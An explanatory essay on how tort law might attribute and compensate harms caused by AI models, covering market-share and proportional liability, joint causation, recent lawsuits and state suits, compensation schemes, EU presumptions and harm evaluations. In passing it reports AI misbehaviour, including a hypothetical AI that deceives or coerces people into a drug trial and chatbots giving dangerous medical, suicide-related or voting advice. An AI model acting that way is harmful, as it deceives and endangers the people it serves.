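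AI models differ in risk, so market share could be a poor measure of the harm each one causes. Suppose three models share the 10 million users in the running example and together add the same 1,000 injuries. Full damages for one injury are again D.

| Model | Users | Added risk per 100,000 | Injuries added | Payment by market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 million | 5 | 300 | 600 D |
| B | 3 million | 10 | 300 | 300 D |
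| C | 1 million | 40 | 400 | 100 D |

Model A's company pays for twice the harm its model added, while model C's company pays for only a quarter of the harm its model added. If C's company removed the danger completely, it would prevent 400 injuries but save only 40 D, because it would still owe 10 percent of the remaining 600 D.

Chat logs can often show which model a person used, which removes the main reason for using market shares. In this example, identification also helps C's users. Their risk is 70 in 100,000 against a baseline of 30, so the probability of causation is at least 0.57 and they can recover in full under the ordinary rule. For A's users, the lower bound is only 0.14.

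Even so, Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for applying market-share liability to AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing and some uses of facial recognition, may not appear for years. The rule could also encourage companies to keep better records of their products. Lior considers it morally justified because companies learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards, so they are all partly responsible for a flawed product.

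Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the rule beyond DES, partly because they look for identical products. Two models built with similar methods may not be equally dangerous, and even one company's model can change from month to month, as GPT-4o did. Companies also have unequal incentives to keep records. A company with a safe model would want logs that clear it, but C's company would pay 100 D if nobody could identify the source and at least 400 D if logs identified it. To address this, a court could presume that missing logs would have counted against the company that failed to keep them.

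Dividing liability by market share makes more sense when the source is unknown and the models share a flaw. For example, several models might learn the same false medical claim from the same web page, and people might pass it on without saying which chatbot they had asked. Even then, a court would need to subtract the injuries that would have happened anyway before dividing liability for the rest.

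### Fairchild and Barker

English courts have divided damages by each defendant's contribution to the risk rather than by its sales. After *Fairchild*, the asbestos case described earlier, the House of Lords decided in *Barker v Corus* (2006) that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. An employer responsible for 30 percent of the risk would pay 30 percent of the damages.

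Full liability makes each employer liable for all of the worker's damages but lets it recover the others' shares from them. If every employer can pay, the worker gets the same total as under proportional liability, the rule in *Barker*. If one employer is bankrupt or can't be found, the worker loses that employer's share under *Barker*, whereas full liability makes the remaining employers cover it.

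Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma, the cancer in these cases, in the Compensation Act 2006. An employer now owes the worker full damages, and a compensation scheme reimburses the employer for what it can't recover from the other employers. Oliphant suggests that similar funds could make full liability fairer elsewhere. A fund could be useful for AI, where a small company might build an app on a large developer's model and then go bankrupt.

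Full liability can also produce strange results when there is a background risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an employer had to pay all of a woman's damages although it was responsible for only 15 percent of her exposure to asbestos. The rest came from the general environment. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative risk in that case at about 1.18, which is lower than the advice model's 1.33. Under the same rule, the advice model's company would owe 4,000 D. Under *Barker*'s approach, it would owe 1,000 D, the harm it added.

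Oliphant also questions the proportional damages in *Sindell*. The case for liability was stronger there than against the two hunters, because every claimant was a victim and every defendant had injured somebody. Yet each drug company owed less than a hunter would. One answer is that sales showed roughly how much harm each company had done. Nobody can measure a hunter's share that way, because one of them did all the harm.

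### Why a joint effect has no unique split

In these cases, each injury had one source that nobody could identify. When two sources act together, both can be full causes of the same injury. Suppose 100,000 people each use two chatbots, either of which would double the baseline risk alone. People who hear the same bad advice twice are much more likely to follow it, so together the chatbots quadruple the risk.

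| Chatbots used | Injuries per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| First only | 60 |
| Second only | 60 |
| Both | 120 |

Together, the two chatbots add 90 injuries. Each would add 30 by itself, and the other 30 come from the combination. Whichever chatbot we introduce first seems to add 30 injuries, and the other seems to add 60. Removing either one would prevent 60 injuries, so their but-for shares overlap, as the attributable fractions did earlier. We already know all four injury rates, so more data wouldn't help us decide who should pay for the 30 injuries that come from the combination.

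Luo and colleagues propose dividing the joint part equally. If only one factor made a difference to a person's injury, that factor gets all the responsibility. If both did, each gets half, whether the injury required both factors or either would have been enough. If the injury would have happened without either factor, neither gets any. In the example, each chatbot gets 45 of the 120 injuries, or 37.5 percent, and the remaining 25 percent is attributed to the baseline.

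An advantage of this rule is that it requires only the four rates, which don't determine how many people belong to each type. For example, there may be 30 people whom only the first chatbot would injure, 30 whom only the second would injure and 30 who are injured only if they use both. The rates would be the same if there were instead 30 people whom either chatbot would injure and 60 who are injured only if they use both. Each chatbot's share is 45 in both cases.

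Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is one-sixth. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

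Each chatbot has a degree of responsibility of 1 when an injury requires both, and one half when either would have been enough. This fits the intuition that a company is more responsible if its model was necessary for the injury. But the degrees can add up to 2, so a court can't use them directly as percentages of damages. The four rates also don't determine the average degree for each chatbot's part in the 120 injuries, which could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.625.

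The rule for dividing responsibility can matter more than which of several rival studies we use. Luo and colleagues use data on lung cancer in which the risk was 0.12 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.95 percent for smokers, 0.67 percent for people exposed to asbestos and 4.51 percent for people with both. The combination of the two exposures accounts for about two-thirds of the last figure. The next table shows how responsibility for lung cancer in a smoker exposed to asbestos changes with how we divide that two-thirds.

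| Who gets the joint part | Smoking | Asbestos | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each, as Luo and colleagues propose | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| In proportion to the separate effects | 58.5% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| All to asbestos | 18.4% | 78.9% | 2.7% |
| All to smoking | 85.1% | 12.2% | 2.7% |

The asbestos company's share ranges from 12 to 79 percent on the same data. An equal split treats a company's negligence and a worker's habit as the same kind of thing, though it may seem the natural compromise. A court might reasonably make the company pay for the whole joint part because it broke a duty to the worker, or reduce his damages because he chose to smoke. Reducing damages would be hard to defend if the other factor were depression, which nobody chooses.

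Luo and colleagues also assume monotonicity, which is doubtful for an advice model, and they assume that neither factor affects the other. The second assumption fails in the earlier example of the depressed man, because the chatbot caused some of his isolation by encouraging him to withdraw. Treating his isolation as a separate factor would make the company's share too small.

### The Los Angeles verdict

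In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury divided responsibility between Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. The suit concerned the design of social media platforms, not a language model. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had used both platforms since childhood and said they had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million (Claims Journal, 2026).

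Kaley's lawyers had to prove that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, but not that it was the only cause (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for only about a minute a day on average.

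The test let the jury hold the companies liable without deciding what percentage of Kaley's illness came from her home life. The 70/30 split divided the award between Meta and Google, so we can't read it as a finding that Instagram caused 70 percent of her depression. A calculation like Luo and colleagues' would have required knowing the risk of depression for someone like Kaley who used neither platform, each one alone, and both. The companies said there was no scientific proof that social media causes any mental health problems.

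The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, because a federal law, Section 230, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers focused instead on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. Separating design from content would be much harder in a chatbot suit, where the claimant usually complains about what the model wrote. The verdict is therefore a limited guide to how a jury would treat OpenAI.

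In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to the claimant's lawyers, she found enough evidence that Instagram's design was a substantial factor and that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026)). Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)), and YouTube followed soon afterwards (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

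Kaley's case was a bellwether, or test case, for about 2,000 similar suits. Lawyers were preparing a second for trial in the autumn, but Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2. The second case therefore produced no verdict to compare with Kaley's.

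### When a developer answers for other people's acts

Meta and Google ran the platforms that Kaley used. An AI developer may instead supply its model to another company, the deployer, which builds the product that people use. Suppose the baseline injury rate is 30 in 100,000 users, and a developer's model would raise it to 32 with the developer's safety instructions in place. A health-app company removes the instructions to make the answers shorter, and the rate rises to 40. Among 10 million users, the app adds 1,000 injuries to the baseline. The model with its instructions would have added 200, and removing them added the other 800.

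Those 800 injuries happened only because the model gives dangerous advice without the instructions and a company removed them. We can't determine from the arithmetic which company should pay, so we have to ask what each should have done.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Ramakrishnan, considers a similar case. A developer gives a university a copy of its model, the university carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may be liable, but that the developer is not liable unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. By the same reasoning, the health-app company should pay for the 800 injuries unless the developer had reason to expect the company to remove the instructions, for example because other customers had already done so.

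He rejects strict liability (liability without proof of fault) as a general rule for misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. It seems implausible that the developer should pay for the theft just because the model taught well. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that developers can't foresee or easily insure against every misuse. Developers also don't receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harms could lead them to withhold useful abilities.

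Supporters of strict liability answer that governments could subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave a developer with a strong reason to block any particular answer that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would solve this problem but be extremely difficult to run. This is a good argument against strict liability for every misuse, but without it some victims will have nobody to sue except a criminal who can't pay.

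Ramakrishnan also considers it indefensible that developers should never be liable for misuse. He would apply negligence law, under which liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, but he leaves the exact limits open. Some other scholars would keep strict liability for abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that courts generally haven't applied strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them.

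Ramakrishnan thinks a family could plausibly recover damages without proving fault if a chatbot actively encouraged a user's suicide. He would not extend this to a case where a user truthfully says he is a lawyer researching AI liability, receives information about suicide in that context and later acts on it. California has passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

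Even if a developer was careless, a claimant usually has to show that the carelessness caused her injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, she has to show that running it would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax this requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that if carelessness makes a certain kind of accident more likely and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. That would help a claimant whose log is already evidence that the model caused her injury. But if juries drew the same inference for every injured user of the advice model, the company would again pay too much.

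The need to prove causation can also reward risky behaviour. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what people do with it. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights can therefore carry less legal risk, even though it is more dangerous. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law partly offsets this, because a court can treat releasing the weights without good reason as careless in itself. The victims would still have to connect the attack to that model, unless courts relaxed the rules of proof for them too.

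## Remedies for harm proved only for a group

Suppose a court accepts that the advice model added 1,000 injuries in a year, but nothing distinguishes the 4,000 injured users from one another. Each user can show only a one-in-four chance that the model caused their injury, so none can win alone, and courts rarely award proportional damages outside medical malpractice. Other remedies treat the users as a group, let a state sue, or change what each user has to prove. If D is again the full damages for one injury, the model added 1,000 D of harm.

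### Class actions

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many others with similar claims. This spreads the cost of experts, which could be high in AI cases. A person with a $100,000 claim would not sue alone if analysing the model cost $200,000. But people who seek damages as a class in an American federal court must show that the questions they share outweigh those that differ from person to person.

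AI can make it easier or harder for people to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let female employees sue as a class, largely because many different managers had decided their pay and promotions. If a single algorithm had made those decisions, the women could have tested it for bias once, on behalf of everyone. Tenants are now suing landlords who set rents with RealPage's software, arguing that sharing the software amounts to price-fixing. The landlords answer that the software only makes recommendations, which would make each rent a separate decision, like those of the Wal-Mart managers.

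But a chatbot can also replace one leaflet with a million different conversations. Two users with the same symptoms may get different advice because they phrased their questions differently or because of random sampling in the model's output. In a suit over the advice model, whether the company tested it properly and how much it raised the injury rate would be questions common to all users. What the model told each user and whether she acted on it would be individual questions.

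Sometimes a court could also use software to answer the individual questions. If a hospital's diagnostic tool was badly designed, experts could run every patient's scan through a better tool and see whose diagnosis changed. For a chatbot, this works well only if the safer design almost never gives the dangerous reply.

In other cases, no amount of rerunning would identify the victims. Suppose, in a hypothetical based on the lawsuit *Newman v. Google*, that a video platform's moderation model rejects videos by Black creators about 20 percent more often than similar videos by other people. If it rejects 600 videos by Black creators and an unbiased model would reject 500, the bias accounts for 100 rejections. But two models that are both unbiased overall can disagree about particular videos, so neither can show which 100 rejections the bias caused.

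Joining the claims doesn't by itself solve the advice model's problem. As *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* recounts, the Supreme Court in *Wal-Mart* also rejected a plan to work out damages from a sample of claims, mocking it as "Trial by Formula". In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the court allowed a class to use statistics that any member could have used in her own suit. But no single user would win her own suit with the advice model's relative risk, so 4,000 users suing together would not win with it either. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* proposes using machine learning to resolve individual questions efficiently. That could help where the users' records differ in informative ways, but no algorithm can distinguish between 4,000 people whose evidence is identical.

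Legislators could help by basing liability on the company's decision to train or release the model, which is the same for every user, rather than on individual conversations. In copyright suits, for example, a developer's records may show whether it trained a model on an author's book, whereas someone would have to examine each output to see whether it copied the book. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that other companies use, although only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Liability for training or releasing the advice model would let its users prove negligence once for everybody, though each would still have to show that the negligence injured her.

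Legislators could therefore also weaken the causation requirement. The table compares three ways to do this, assuming that the model never prevents an injury and that everyone who is eligible files a claim.

| Rule | Who receives money | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum for everyone the company exposed, here 0.0001 D | All 10 million users | 1,000 D |
| A presumption that the model caused each injury | 4,000 injured users, in full | 4,000 D |
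| The total added harm, shared among the injured | 4,000 injured users, a quarter of D each | 1,000 D |

*Baker v. CVS* relies on a rule like the first. A job applicant argued that the pharmacy chain's video-interview software amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to require. On that theory, CVS is liable to every applicant it tested, whatever the software concluded about them. This makes sense when using the tool is itself the wrong. But under the same rule, if D is $1 million, a user of the advice model who had a heart attack would receive $100, the same as someone who had asked about a rash and recovered. After *TransUnion*, federal courts would also probably dismiss the uninjured users' claims.

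The law professor David Rosenberg proposed that courts handle mass exposure to toxic substances by dividing the total damages among the class. The class would have to prove the company's wrongdoing and the number of added injuries, but not who suffered them. The company would have the same incentive as under proportional damages in individual suits, and the real victims would still receive too little, but the courts would avoid 4,000 trials.

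A court using this method might also overlook the moral question of whether the company should get credit for people it protected at the expense of those it injured. The method gives full credit, because the total reflects only the net increase in injuries. A class limited to users who live far from a clinic would avoid this and produce a larger award, so how lawyers define the class can affect the award as much as the rule for damages.

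Courts have been reluctant to adopt Rosenberg's approach without legislation. Chang argues that under current Supreme Court doctrine, most proposed classes seeking actual damages in copyright suits against AI developers can't proceed as classes. Courts also enforce contracts in which users agree to arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. If a legislature created a group claim but left these obstacles in place, plaintiffs might be unable to use it.

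### Suits by states

A state doesn't need to assemble a class to sue. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, contains ten counts. Four rely on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the rest include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The counts differ in how much Florida has to prove about causation.

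| Claim | What Florida must show | Is causation of injury needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment | Not for any particular user |
| Unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Yes, but figures for a group might be enough |
| Negligence or defective design | Lack of care, or a dangerous design | Yes: it must have caused damage to the state or its citizens |
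| Public nuisance | Harm to public health or an annoyance to the community | Yes, at the level of the community |

The eight states that sued in October allege violations of their own consumer fraud acts (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The 2021 text of Iowa's act makes deception unlawful even if it misled or damaged nobody (Iowa Legislature, *Consumer frauds*). Arizona has a similar rule (Arizona Legislature, *Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions*). Iowa generally doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a false claim or suffered damage to get an injunction, but the act makes an exception for allegations that a company concealed or omitted an important fact. That exception could matter in a suit that accuses OpenAI partly of failing to warn users.

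Iowa law also makes the state's case easier to prove by requiring a company that advertises certain uses or benefits of its product to show that it had a reasonable basis for the claim. A company that advertised an advice model as safe without measuring injuries could therefore lose because it had no injury data, whereas in an ordinary injury suit the lack of data would usually hurt the claimant.

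Injured people would find it much harder to recover damages under Iowa's consumer law. The Iowa Legislature's *Private Right of Action for Consumer Frauds Act* (2009) limits compensation to damages that the prohibited practice proximately caused, and excludes damages for bodily injury, mental distress and loss of life. A user might recover her subscription fee under this act, but she would need a different kind of claim for a heart attack.

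A successful state suit would not necessarily compensate her either. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates. In Iowa, the penalties go into the state's general fund. Iowa courts can also order a company to return money it obtained by deception, but for a chatbot this would mainly mean subscription fees.

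The penalties depend little on the number of injuries. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including violations the company should have known about. The maximum would be $10 billion if a court counted each of a million users as a separate violation, but only $10,000 if it counted one misleading advertisement as one violation. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but repeating the same conduct to more people doesn't by itself create more violations. A company could pay far more or far less than the harm it added, depending on how judges count violations.

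A deception claim can also succeed or fail regardless of the harm done. If the advice model's company had prominently warned users about the extra 10 injuries per 100,000, it might defeat the claim even though the model still injured 1,000 more people. Conversely, a company could lose even if its false safety claims hurt nobody. The unfairness test considers the harm more directly, but it requires judging whether benefits to some users outweigh injuries to others.

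In an interview that Opsahl quotes, Altman argued for accepting such a trade-off, saying the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied that she and her colleagues refuse to accept that. Neither position settles a claim of unfairness, because a court should also ask whether a safer design would have kept the benefits while causing fewer injuries.

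Court orders may be the most useful part of these suits, because a judge can require a safer product without knowing whom the old one hurt. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta agreed in August to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The measures didn't apply to its competitors. OpenAI says it already has protections for children and wants policies that cover the whole industry. Some of the states' demands go well beyond past injuries and, according to Xinhua, would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values.

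### Compensation schemes for radiation

Governments and employers have sometimes avoided lawsuits by paying people according to the probability of causation. The American programme for nuclear weapons workers is the most elaborate example. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) defines this probability the same way as the excess fraction, which is 0.25 for the advice model.

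The programme's software calculates a range of possible values for the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer. The range reflects uncertainty about her dose, the effect of each dose and other factors such as smoking. She qualifies for compensation if the 99th percentile of that range is at least 50 percent, so she can qualify even when the best estimate is below 50 percent.

Under this rule, claimants benefit from poor data. Suppose researchers compare 150,000 users of the advice model with 150,000 similar non-users and find 60 injuries against 45. The best estimate of the probability of causation is 0.25, but allowing for chance, the 99th percentile is about 0.53. All 4,000 injured users would qualify, and compensating them in full would cost 4,000 D. If the model were equally dangerous but researchers instead compared 10 million users with 10 million non-users and found 4,000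 injuries against 3,000, the 99th percentile would be about 0.29 and nobody would qualify.

There is good reason for this generosity towards nuclear workers, who were exposed to radiation while working for the government's weapons programme and had little control over the quality of the dose records. When doctors find a secondary cancer but not where it started, officials also choose the possible origin that gives the highest probability of causation. Some groups of workers, known as the Special Exposure Cohort, can qualify for compensation for certain cancers without an individual estimate. However, the federal government pays, so the compensation scheme gives its contractors little financial reason to reduce exposure.

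A fixed threshold also makes small errors important, because a worker whose result is 49.9 percent instead of 50 percent receives nothing instead of the full award. NIOSH, the federal institute that estimates the workers' doses, said in an August 2024 notice in its *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates* that it was examining the precision of its 99th-percentile calculations, which matters for results close to 50 percent.

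Britain's Compensation Scheme for Radiation-Linked Diseases, which British Nuclear Fuels and its trade unions established in 1982, has a more gradual scale.

| Probability of causation | Share of full compensation |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | None |
| 20% to just under 30% | 25% |
| 30% to just under 40% | 50% |
| 40% to just under 50% | 75% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

On this scale, each injured user of the advice model would receive a quarter of D, which happens to equal her proportional share, and the company would pay 1,000 D in total. If the probability were 0.30 instead of 0.25, each user would receive half of D, well above her proportional share. If the comparator were the feasible safer design, the probability would be only 0.10 and nobody would receive anything, although the model would still have added 400 injuries. A company that funded the scheme would have a strong incentive to get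 the probability just below a threshold, and less reason to make improvements that left it within the same band.

An AI scheme would lack most of the data that these calculations require. The American programme uses yearly estimates of each worker's dose of each type of radiation. It combines these with the worker's age, sex and diagnosis in risk models for 33 cancers. The models rely mostly on studies of survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Even if an AI scheme had complete chat logs, it would have no established unit for measuring a dose of bad advice, and researchers have not followed a large group of users for decades.

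Even if researchers had credible estimates of the harm caused by AI models, those estimates might not apply to current models. The radiation programme must already allow for differences between Japanese survivors and American workers, but radiation doesn't change over time, whereas a company may replace a chatbot several times before researchers finish studying it. With such weak evidence, an AI scheme that used the 99th percentile could pay almost everybody, while one that required a best estimate of 50 percent could pay nobody. The British scale would be a better starting point for AI, but someone would first have to establish credible estimates for particular models and injuries.

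### Presumptions in European law

The European Union has instead changed who has to prove what. Its revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products. A substantial update can bring an existing AI system under the new rules.

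The injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but she normally has to prove a defect, her damage and a causal link between them. Article 10 relaxes this in two ways:

- If she proves that the product was defective and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever she has shown to be likely.

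The company can rebut either presumption. If it fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes a defect, but that alone doesn't establish causation.

Suppose a court finds the advice model defective because it tells people with chest pain to wait. A heart attack that worsens without treatment is an injury typical of that defect. If all 4,000 injured users had asked about chest pain, the court could presume causation for each of them. The company would then have to prove that a particular user would have suffered the same injury anyway. It couldn't prove this from the population figures alone, just as the user couldn't prove causation from them, so the company would pay 4,000 D instead of nothing.

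The rule for complex cases may help these users less. A user who can show only a one-in-four chance can't benefit from the rule if a national court takes "likely" to mean a probability above one half, though she might if the court accepts a lower probability. Courts in different countries could reach different results until the EU's Court of Justice gives a common interpretation.

Presumptions give companies a strong incentive to fix defects and keep logs that might clear them. They are hard on a company that has slightly raised the risk of a common injury, because it may have to compensate thousands of people it didn't hurt. They also don't help users if the court decides that the model wasn't defective, even if it raised the injury rate. A presumption is fairest when the claimant has some evidence about her own case, such as a log showing that she received the dangerous advice, and the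 company holds any evidence that could show another cause.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

All these remedies work only if a court can make the company pay. A company that caused a catastrophe might owe far more than it owned, or no court might be left to order payment. The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster.

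One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. A court can award those people compensation in the ordinary way. But if the system stopped short of something much worse only because its goals or abilities were limited, the company that deployed it might later deploy a more capable system with the same fault.

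Suppose a company's model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and the company could pay at most $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $900 million. If the same fault has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $9 billion after such an accident would add the missing $900 million to the company's expected liability. The company would then have reason to spend money on preventing the disaster.

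The victims of the smaller accident would have to prove that the model injured them, as in any other suit, and also establish the size of the larger risk, which would be much harder. If the chance of disaster were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the correct award would fall from $9 billion to $90 million. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. Weil could reply that ignoring the risk amounts to treating it as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. But a jury that has just heard about a frightening accident may not be the best body to estimate the risk.

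American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop, and the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of harm, an award of $9 billion would be 900 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. Legislators could authorise larger awards, but they couldn't remove the constitutional limit.

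Paying the money to the accident's victims would also be odd, since the award reflects a danger to everybody. A public fund for safety research might be a better recipient. A company facing a $9 billion award might also try harder to conceal small accidents than to prevent large ones. And the proposal works only if smaller accidents happen first and come from the same faults as the disaster. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, a court would never have the chance to impose the damages.

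## Designing harm evaluations that support attribution

Most of these remedies require an estimate of how many injuries a model added, which is assumed in the running example. Developers and outside testers usually measure a model's outputs instead, for example by counting its wrong answers to medical questions, but an output normally injures nobody until someone acts on it.

### From faulty outputs to injuries

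A chain of factors connects the two:

added injuries = uses × share of faulty outputs × (chance of injury after a faulty output − chance after the comparator's output) − injuries prevented

Suppose each of the advice model's 10 million users asks it for help once during the year, and 2 percent get a faulty reply, such as advice to wait when they should go to hospital. Of those people, 0.6 percent suffer the injury. Without AI, 0.1 percent of the same people would have suffered it. If the model's good replies prevent no injuries, the calculation is:

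10,000,000 × 2% × (0.6% − 0.1%) = 1,000

The 200,000 people who receive faulty replies suffer 1,200 injuries instead of 200. Everyone else suffers 2,800 either way, so the totals are 4,000 injuries with the faulty replies and 3,000 without them. The baseline risk for people who receive faulty replies is 0.1 percent, higher than the overall average of 0.03 percent, because people who ask about worrying symptoms are already in more danger. If the model's good replies prevented 400 injuries, the net increase would be 600 instead of 1,000, but a test that counts errors would give the same result.

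Such a test estimates only the 2 percent. Suppose a company knows the first two factors exactly, but only knows that a faulty reply raises the chance of injury by between 0.16 and 1.6 percentage points. Its estimate of the injuries the model adds would then range from 320 to 3,200, and all of that tenfold uncertainty would come from the last factor.

Uncertainty about the fault rate may matter much less. Suppose the company also knows only that the rate is between 1 and 4 percent. If both ranges are 95 percent ranges, with independent errors that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the range for added injuries widens only to about 260 to 3,800. Spending the whole budget on measuring the fault rate more precisely would therefore barely narrow that range.

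### Counting uses and faults

The factors have to use the same unit. If 10 million users each ask five questions a year and 2 percent of the replies are faulty, the model gives a million faulty replies a year. Multiplying that million by a chance of injury calculated per user would exaggerate the harm. An evaluator should also count people who reach the model through other companies' apps, since the developer's figures for its own chatbot may leave them out.

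The share of faulty outputs depends on which messages the testers send. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's health chatbot with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for patients whose breathing was about to fail. If one message in 100 from real users described an emergency, these errors would make up about 0.5 percent of all replies. The test is more useful for finding the situations in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice than for estimating how often it does so in real use. The chatbot handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but in borderline cases its advice changed, usually towards less urgent care, when friends or family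 played down the symptoms.

The format of the questions matters too. A reply to that test, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), found that five newer models did better on messages written the way patients write than on exam-style questions. A fault rate measured with exam-style questions could therefore be wrong for actual users, even if every answer was graded correctly.

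Even a large sample of outputs can establish little about harm, as a test of seven chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows. The nonprofit behind the test had analysed 151,872 answers on voting and candidates by late October (Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about 14 percent of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

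Nobody measured how many people failed to vote as a result. Suppose a million voters each asked one such question, and 59,000 got a misleading answer. If one in 100 of those missed the election because of it, 590 people would have lost their vote, and if one in ten did, 5,900 would have. Some might have got the deadline wrong anyway, from a friend or an old web page, so an evaluator would also need to know how often voters make this mistake without using a model.

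Even the fault rate can be disputed. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, but an incomplete answer may be harmless. In the October test, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three. According to McQue, Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

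*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for making test messages more realistic. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After each release, OpenAI ran the same grader on real conversations to see how accurately the tests had predicted the model's behaviour.

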